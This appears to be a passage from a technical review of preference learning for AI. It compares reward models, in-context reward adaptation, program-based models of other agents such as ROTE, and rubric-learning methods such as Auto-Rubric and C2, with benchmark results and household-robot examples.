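The new model was tested for a bias towards length on the hard part of RM-Bench, in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score fell from the ordinary model's 0.488 to 0.123, without any explicit instruction to ignore length. But accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, where guessing would give 50%, so the new model still usually scored the worse answer higher.

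Duan and colleagues then trained two chatbots with a larger version of the reward model. For the first, the average accuracy on eight tests rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, with about two thirds of the gain coming from one trivia test. For the second, it rose only from 62.1% to 62.3%. (These averages are recalculated from the individual scores. The paper prints lower averages for the original chatbots, which makes the gains look larger.)

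Two experts also compared answers from the first trained chatbot and the original one on 50 prompts. They preferred the trained chatbot 51% of the time and the original 31%. This shows that the training helped, but a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model might have improved too. In a more direct test, reward models chose the best of several answers. Duan and colleagues report that stronger selection eventually made the ordinary model's choices worse according to a separate "gold" reward model, while their own model's choices continued to agree with it. They have not tested long conversations or chatbots that use tools.

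The factors make the reward model partly readable. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe the most important ones and found seven families, such as safety refusals and step-by-step guidance. Three of the seven are missing from at least one of the four repeat runs in their table, although they say that the same families appeared when they changed the random seed, the base model or the dataset. In two of the repeat runs, one factor appears under both "safety refusal" and "unsafe compliance".

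### Examples in the prompt

Hong and colleagues adapt a reward model to a new person or standard without changing its weights. The user puts a few example preference pairs in the prompt, and the model uses them to score new answers. Its hidden variable z is the probability that answer A is preferred to answer B under the standard the examples reflect.

For each answer, the network outputs a utility u and a confidence s. These determine a Beta distribution, a common family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1, as the approximate posterior for z:

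μ = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))]

τ = softplus(s(A)) + softplus(s(B)) + 1, where softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x))

The mean μ is the Bradley-Terry probability from the first section with β = 1, and τ determines how narrow the distribution is. If μ = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.16 when τ = 5 and 0.06 when τ = 50.

A learner that starts with a uniform prior and sees A beat B three times would also reach a mean of 0.8 with τ = 5, just by counting. Hong and colleagues' network can't count in this way because the examples concern other questions. It has to learn during training how examples about one question bear on another. They trained it on the Skywork data, with one to 16 example pairs in each prompt, to minimise

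loss = −E[log z] + (λ / N) · (divergence of the posterior from the uniform distribution)

Here A is the answer the judge preferred, E is the average over the posterior, N is the number of example pairs, and λ is usually 0.1. The first term pushes z towards 1, and the second pulls the posterior back towards uniform. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a single pair is lowest at

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ) and τ = 2 + N/λ

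The best μ is 11/12 (about 0.92) with one example and 161/162 (about 0.994) with 16. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, keeps falling without limit on the gap between the two scores. The best τ rises from 12 with one example to 162 with 16, whatever the examples contain, because the designers made the second term shrink with N. The confidence the model outputs therefore depends partly on that design choice as well as on how informative the examples are.

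The table shows the average accuracy on RM-Bench:

| Model | No examples | 1 example | 8 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary reward model | 70.2% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Hong and colleagues' model | not reported | 60.5% | 67.6% | 70.8% |

On this benchmark, the new model needs 64 examples to match an ordinary model given none. Its advantage is that it can follow a different standard. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples on two tests of safety and helpfulness, its judgments matched the reversed labels up to 89% of the time.

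They also reversed some of the labels and checked whether the share of new pairs on which the model followed the reversed standard was close to the share of labels reversed. On safety data with 32 examples, the average gap between the two shares was 0.10, compared with 0.25 for a version without the pull towards the uniform prior. A small gap is desirable if the examples mix two standards, but if they come from one person who makes random mistakes, a robot should follow the standard that most of the labels fit on every new pair.

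The uniform prior gives each answer the same probability of being preferred, so it doesn't favor any values. The model's biases come from its preference training and from the text it learned from earlier, which acts as an unplanned prior. The model can follow standards its designers did not foresee, including harmful ones. Hong and colleagues recommend restricting who can supply examples and keeping separate safety filters.

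### Learned priors and written ones

Ong, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Programming Versus Meta-Learning as Models of Cognition*, object that meta-learning works only when the training data are similar enough to later cases. They argue that people also build new theories and revise old ones, which probabilistic programming can represent as writing or rewriting code. They add that assumptions are explicit in a program but implicit in a meta-learned network. They are discussing models of human thought, but both points apply to reward models.

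The commentary by Ong and colleagues responds to an article by Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues. As the commentary presents it, the article favours meta-learning partly because exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable, and partly because meta-learning doesn't require anybody to specify a Bayesian model. Ong and colleagues reply that Bayesian modellers have long used approximations, and that having to specify the model is a virtue because it forces researchers to say what problem people are solving.

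For reward models, the second argument for meta-learning is stronger. Hong and colleagues note that people's preferences often mix many qualities that are hard to list in advance, so a designer who writes a prior by hand can easily leave one out. A prior learned from 1,000 homes may include preferences that no designer would have thought of.

A learned prior isn't strictly limited to its training tasks. MandRIL's training determines the shape of the prior, but the network can still represent reward functions unlike any it was trained on, and further gradient steps can reach some of them. An owner with unusual tastes would probably need to give more demonstrations than others. Hong and colleagues' model has less room to adjust, because its weights stay fixed and it can learn about a new person only from examples in its prompt. Still, it kept improving up to 64 examples, four times as many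 as in any training prompt.

The objection about inspection is harder to answer. In the grammar for reward programs, a designer can read the probability of each rule and change it. MandRIL's prior is a set of initial weights that make a poor reward function until the network adapts, so the rewards they produce reveal little about what the network will learn easily. To change the prior, a designer would have to change the training tasks and retrain. Duan and colleagues' model is easier to edit, because a designer could set a factor's weight to zero, but they would first have to establish what the factor means.

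Hidden assumptions are especially risky when people share a weakness. Suppose most owners in the 100 homes forget to turn the heating off when they open a window. MandRIL's softmax choice model doesn't account for forgetting, so it would learn a prior that the next owner likes heating an open room. Data from more such homes would strengthen the mistake. A probabilistic program could include forgetting in its choice model and still learn from the other homes how common each preference is. Ong and colleagues favour a similar kind of hybrid, in which a trained network makes inference fast when a familiar model applies, and the program computes the answer explicitly when the model is new or has changed.

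## Can a language model propose the hypotheses?

A probabilistic program can allow for forgetting only if someone thinks to include it. Language models are trained on many accounts of what people want and the mistakes they make, so they may suggest explanations that a designer would miss. In several recent systems, a language model uses the data to write candidate programs or criteria, and a separate procedure keeps the ones that fit. GRACE does this with reward functions in Python.

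Suppose again that the household robot's owner likes a room when exactly one of "window open" and "heating on" is true. A designer who allows only single-feature rules gives this taste a probability of zero. A language model that reads a list of 20 marked rooms may spot the pattern and write the rule, even though nobody listed it beforehand. Bayes' rule can then weigh it against the other candidates. In principle, the hypothesis space now contains everything that Python or English can express, but in any one run the posterior covers only the few dozen candidates that the language model wrote.

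### Other people as short programs

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, apply this idea to predicting what someone will do next. They start from the observation that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. Their method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), describes a person as a Python program that takes in the current situation and returns an action. It works as follows:

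1. A language model reads a record of what the person has done so far and writes 30 programs that might explain it.
2. The computer runs each program on the recorded situations and compares its predictions with the person's actions.
3. Bayes' rule gives each program a weight.
4. If a program gets none of 20 actions right, the language model writes a replacement, up to twice.
5. The programs vote on the next action in proportion to their weights.

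The programs are mostly deterministic and people are not, so the likelihood includes an error rate ε:

P(a | o, λ) = 1 − ε if program λ predicts action a in situation o

P(a | o, λ) = ε / (|A| − 1) for each of the other actions

Here |A| is the number of possible actions. With six actions and ε = 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02, so every wrong prediction divides a program's weight by 45 relative to a program that was right. A program that predicts 18 of 20 actions correctly has a likelihood 45³, or about 91,000, times that of one that predicts 15. The error rate plays a similar role to β in softmax choice. But softmax choice makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, while ROTE makes all mistakes equally likely because its programs don't measure how bad a mistake is.

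A program's prior is the probability that the language model assigns to its text, which is the product of its token probabilities. Like the grammar for reward programs, this tends to favour short programs. It isn't strictly a prior, because the language model is given the person's actions before it assigns these probabilities. The likelihood then counts the same actions again, which can make ROTE more confident than the data justify.

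Updating the weights and replacing failed programs is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, as is the particle filter of Zhu, Katt and Kaski. Jha and colleagues found that replacing programs improved early predictions when ROTE had only a few programs. The benefit shrank with more programs, because the first batch was usually varied enough.

### Patrols, blocks and household chores

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two environments. Construction is a small grid with walls and coloured blocks, where an agent has six actions. They wrote ten scripts for the agent, ranging from simple patrols along the walls to planned routes that bring a green block to a corner. They also had ten people act out the scripts without seeing the code. Partnr is a simulator of homes and offices in which assistants run by language models do chores such as tidying toys. There, ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools an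 assistant would use next.

They compared ROTE with three other methods. Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to copy actions, and in Construction it learned from 900 trajectories. Direct prompting asks a language model for the next action. The third method, from *AutoToM* (2025), also has a language model propose hypotheses, but about the person's beliefs and goals, and then applies Bayesian inverse planning. It has no fixed list of possible goals or beliefs, and it revises its model of the person based on its own results.

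The table shows the best accuracy of each method that uses a language model:

| What the method predicts | AutoToM | Direct prompting | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| next ten actions of scripted agents | 20.2% | 34.0% | 52.2% |
| next ten actions of people | 15.6% | 17.6% | 32.9% |
| next tool in Partnr | 5.0% | 33.3% | 53.7% |

ROTE was also significantly more accurate than behaviour cloning in both environments, for people as well as scripted agents. The table slightly favours ROTE, because it reports each method's best result across three language models and, for ROTE only, the best of four versions.

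Picking one of six actions at random would be right 16.7% of the time, so on human play direct prompting barely beat guessing and AutoToM did not beat it. AutoToM scored zero on every dataset with two of the three language models, which suggests that these small models failed to produce output it could use. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against inferring goals in general.

In another study, 25 people watched 20 steps of somebody else's play and predicted the next five actions. Jha and colleagues report that, on average, ROTE predicted people's next actions about as accurately as these participants did. ROTE did better on some repetitive movements, such as going up where possible and otherwise down, but people did much better when the player was patrolling clockwise or pursuing a goal such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

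The designer still builds in assumptions, because the prompt tells the language model to write a machine with a few internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. Jha and colleagues varied how strictly the model had to follow this format. A strict format didn't hurt predictions of scripted agents, but it made predictions significantly worse in Partnr, where the assistants pursue goals in rooms they can't fully see.

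### What a script leaves out

ROTE doesn't recover rewards. Jha and colleagues say that their method only predicts actions, unlike methods that infer beliefs and goals. In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, ROTE estimates a person's policy, and every reward function is compatible with that policy under some planner. For example, one program that Jha and colleagues print makes the agent pick up a block when it is standing on one and otherwise move in a random open direction, but doesn't indicate what the block is for.

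This is not a handicap while the script still applies, since an agent that patrols counterclockwise does so on any grid. In one test, ROTE was given 20 steps of a scripted agent's behavior and then had to predict the agent's actions on a different grid, without updating its programs. It was less accurate than on the original grid but still more accurate than the other methods.

A script becomes a handicap when the reason for the behaviour matters. Suppose a robot's owner opens the kitchen window every morning at seven, while frying breakfast. The script "at seven, open the window" predicts this perfectly until somebody installs an extractor fan. A robot that has learned that the owner dislikes smoke can work out that the fan will clear it, so the window can stay shut in January. A robot with only the script will still expect the window to be open, and will open it if it is trying to help.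 The script also preserves the owner's mistakes, such as leaving the heating on because they usually forget to turn it off.

Scripts are enough for a robot that only has to get out of somebody's way in a corridor. They are also fast, because once the language model has written them as programs, the computer can run them many steps ahead without querying the model again. But a robot that acts on its owner's behalf needs hypotheses about what is good.

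### Seventy preference pairs

A rubric, a list of criteria in words, is such a hypothesis. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, learn one from preference pairs without training any network. Most of them work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models used in the study, and the others at Ant Group. In their method, which later papers call Auto-Rubric, a language model judge reads two answers and a rubric and picks the better answer. The rubric replaces the weights that training would normally adjust.

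The rubric is built up in batches of ten pairs:

1. For each pair, a language model writes criteria that explain why people preferred one answer.
2. It judges the pair again using these criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises them and tries again, up to ten times.
3. The new criteria join those kept from earlier batches.
4. The computer selects a varied subset of this pool and drops the rest.
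5. The procedure repeats until two batches in a row add almost nothing new.
6. The language model arranges the surviving criteria under five headings.

Step 2 works like the check in ROTE, except that each set of criteria passes or fails instead of being given a probability. The first criteria picked the preferred answer in 86.1% of pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and this rose to 95.8% after nine rounds of revision.

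Step 4 needs a measure of variety. An embedding model turns each criterion into a list of numbers, so that criteria with similar meanings get similar lists. Xie and colleagues then look for the set with the highest coding rate:

C = ½ · log det(I + EᵀE / (t² · m))

Here E holds the embeddings of the m criteria in the set, I is the identity matrix, and t is a tolerance, which they set to 0.5. The determinant, det, measures the volume that the embeddings span. Suppose each embedding has length 1. A single criterion then has a coding rate of ½ · log 5 = 0.80. Adding a second criterion with an unrelated meaning, so that the two embeddings are at right angles, raises the rate to ½ · log 9 = 1.10. Adding an exact copy instead leaves it at 0.80. If the set already holds two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of one lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, because m has grown and the volume hasn't grown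 enough to compensate.

This is why the procedure stops by itself. On HelpSteer3, it stopped after seven batches, or 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues conclude that a compact set of criteria governs people's preferences. But the coding rate measures only how different the criteria are from each other, not how many pairs each one explains or how much people care about it. The judge has to weigh the criteria against each other in each case.

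### What did the pairs add?

With the learned rubric, the judge Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well a judge picks the best answer. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, scored 78.20%. It was trained on 26 million preference pairs, about 370,000 times as many as were used to learn the rubric.

The full results of Xie and colleagues put this in a different light:

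| Judge or reward model | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unaided | 74.37% | 81.84% |
| Qwen3-8B with five example pairs in the prompt | 72.57% | 79.32% |
| Qwen3-8B with the hand-written Arena-Hard prompt | 78.93% | 82.25% |
| Qwen3-8B with ICAI, an earlier way of extracting principles from preferences | 79.73% | 84.45% |
| Qwen3-8B with the learned rubric | 80.91% | 84.60% |
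| Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B | 78.20% | 81.98% |
| Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B | 86.50% | 90.93% |

The 70 preference pairs don't include what Qwen3 had learned before the experiment. Without any pairs from the study, the unaided judge scored 74.37%, and its average over the four benchmarks was level with that of the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B. The rubric learned from the 70 pairs added 6.54 points, about two more than a hand-written prompt, which added 4.56 without using any pairs.

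The learned rubric is more reliable than the hand-written prompt. The Arena-Hard prompt lowered the judge's score on the original RewardBench from 92.93% to 85.63%, while the learned rubric raised the score on all four benchmarks. With the larger Qwen3-32B as judge, the hand-written prompt did slightly better on RewardBench 2 (83.22% against 82.27%) but worse on average.

The rubric's success depends heavily on the judge's pretraining. When Xie and colleagues gave the same rubric to Llama 3.1 8B, the model's score on RewardBench 2 rose only from 43.80% to 45.36%. The Skywork model, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on millions of preference pairs, scored 86.50%. The rubric draws out an ability to judge that Qwen3 already has. Xie and colleagues describe the rubric as a multiplier of the judge's ability, not a substitute for it.

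The rubric's content also suggests that the preference pairs mainly elicit standards the judge has already learned. Its five headings are factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, full coverage of the question, and fidelity to the tone and context of a story or conversation. Anybody who writes instructions for a judge would include most of these. The choice of pairs also hardly mattered, which is consistent with this explanation: when Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure five times with different pairs, the score on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of only 0.38 points.

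There are two more reasons for caution about the comparison with Skywork. Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size of the smaller judge, wrote the criteria. On RewardBench 2, the judge also reasoned through each question ten times and took a majority vote, whereas a conventional reward model computes its score once. Voting doesn't explain the gain over the unaided judge, which also used it.

Explicit criteria may still make a reward harder to exploit. Xie and colleagues trained a chatbot on pairs that the judge had labelled using the rubric. In a comparison that corrects for length and formatting, their chatbot won 57.0% of the time against a reference model, while a chatbot trained with Skywork's rewards won 50.3%. Without the correction, the Skywork chatbot won slightly more often, 55.1% to 54.2%. The Skywork results come from another group's paper, so the two training runs may have differed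 in other ways.

### Criteria that mislead the judge

A language model can also write bad criteria. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had two small language models write rubrics for difficult pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. GPT-5 then rated each rubric from 1 to 5, partly on how well it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. On 300 pairs that had at least one good and one bad rubric, the judges' accuracy was:

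| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| rated 4 or 5 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| rated 1 or 2 | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Judges did worse with a bad rubric than with none. The gains from good rubrics and the losses from bad ones roughly cancelled out, so having judges write their own criteria barely helped. Part of the gap between good and bad rubrics comes from how they were rated, because GPT-5 took the correct answer into account. The gap still shows that judges follow the criteria they receive, including misleading ones.

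Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy, also called C2, teaches the judge to distrust some rubrics. It needs only ordinary preference pairs. For each pair, a language model writes 16 rubrics, and the computer measures the judge's margin with each of them:

m = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

A rubric counts as helpful if its margin is above both zero and the margin without a rubric, and as misleading if its margin is below both. Suppose the judge on its own gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 has a margin of 1.39 and is helpful. One that lowers it to 0.3 has a margin of −0.85 and is misleading. One that lowers it to 0.55 is neither, because it reduces the margin but the judge still gets the pair right.

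The most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair then serve as training examples. One network learns to write rubrics like the helpful ones. The judge learns to label a rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before it decides, and if it chooses "misleading", it judges the pair again without the rubric.

With about 5,000 preference pairs, this raised Qwen3-8B's average on four benchmarks to 78.5%, from 74.7% for a judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics. Tulu3-8B's average rose from 55.0% to 58.3%. Bad rubrics also reduced the judges' accuracy less. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the C2 judge's fell from 76% to 70%. The weaker Tulu3 judge sometimes rejected good rubrics, so it did slightly worse than a judge that used every rubric when nearly all of them were good.

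A comparison in C2 also measures how much a language model's own knowledge contributes. Tulu3 averaged 52.8% with rubrics it wrote itself and 70.4% with rubrics from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The model that writes the rubrics is given both answers, so the larger model's rubrics may reflect its judgment of those answers as well as general standards.

Other groups also use preference labels to filter or train the proposals. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) first have a language model compare the two answers and quote evidence for each difference. They keep a rubric only if a judge using it reproduces the human label. They also found that many criteria in an existing dataset were redundant, since deleting one or two at random from each example changed accuracy by less than half a point. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM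 Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the rubric as a hidden cause of the preference. They alternate between training the judge and training the rubric writer, keeping the other fixed each time.

Gains of a few points in this field need careful interpretation because baselines vary between papers. On RM-Bench, Xie and colleagues report 86.9% for the unaided Qwen3-8B, while Kawabata and Sugawara report 80.1%. This 6.8-point difference is larger than the gain either group reports for its method with Qwen3-8B on the same test, which is 1.4 points for the learned rubric and 6.5 for C2.

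### Values the language model doesn't think of

A language model can propose almost any hypothesis, and it does so after being shown the data, unlike a designer who lists the hypotheses beforehand. If none of its candidates fits, the system can ask for more, as ROTE does, or show the model the failures and ask for a revision, as GRACE does. A robot whose owner has an unusual taste may therefore still learn it, unlike the robot with 20 single-feature rules.

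A candidate that the language model never writes has no weight in the posterior, just like one that a designer left out. If the model would write the right explanation once in 100 attempts on average, 30 independent attempts will all miss it 74% of the time. At a rate of once in 1,000, they will miss it 97% of the time. The omission won't always show up as a poor fit, because a common explanation may fit the few relevant observations equally well.

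The data can leave a value out too. If a value decides only one preference pair in 100, a random sample of 70 pairs will contain no example of it about half the time. A procedure that ends when the criteria stop getting more varied can't distinguish a value that nobody holds from one that hasn't appeared in the sample yet. Grouping 60 criteria under five headings may then obscure the rarer values that did appear.

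The language model's proposals reflect its training data, and probably also the preferences that reward models inherit from their base models. Checking proposals against preference pairs removes those that contradict the pairs, but it can't correct a bias on a question that no pair addresses. If the same language model also applies the criteria, its preferences influence the result a second time. A criterion such as "respects the user's interests" is readable, but the weights of the model that applies it determine what it means in a particular case.

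Comparisons with human-written criteria suggest that the gaps are real. *RubricBench* (2026) tests several ways of producing rubrics, including Auto-Rubric, and finds that judges do persistently worse with criteria they generate themselves than with human ones. Giving the judges more test-time computation doesn't eliminate this difference. In *RubricRAG* (2026), scores based on generated rubrics had a rank correlation of only 0.33 to 0.55 with scores based on human rubrics. The correlation was highest when the language model could first look up existing rubrics for similar questions.

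Suppose the robot's owner leaves the hall lamp on all night on the same date each year, in memory of somebody. If the robot asks a language model why the lamp is still on at midnight, the model will probably answer that the owner forgot to turn it off. Both explanations fit a single night, but forgetting is more common and so has the higher prior, and the robot turns off the lamp. If the owner gets up and turns it back on, forgetting no longer explains the data. The robot can then ask the language model for other explanations, or it can ask the owner.
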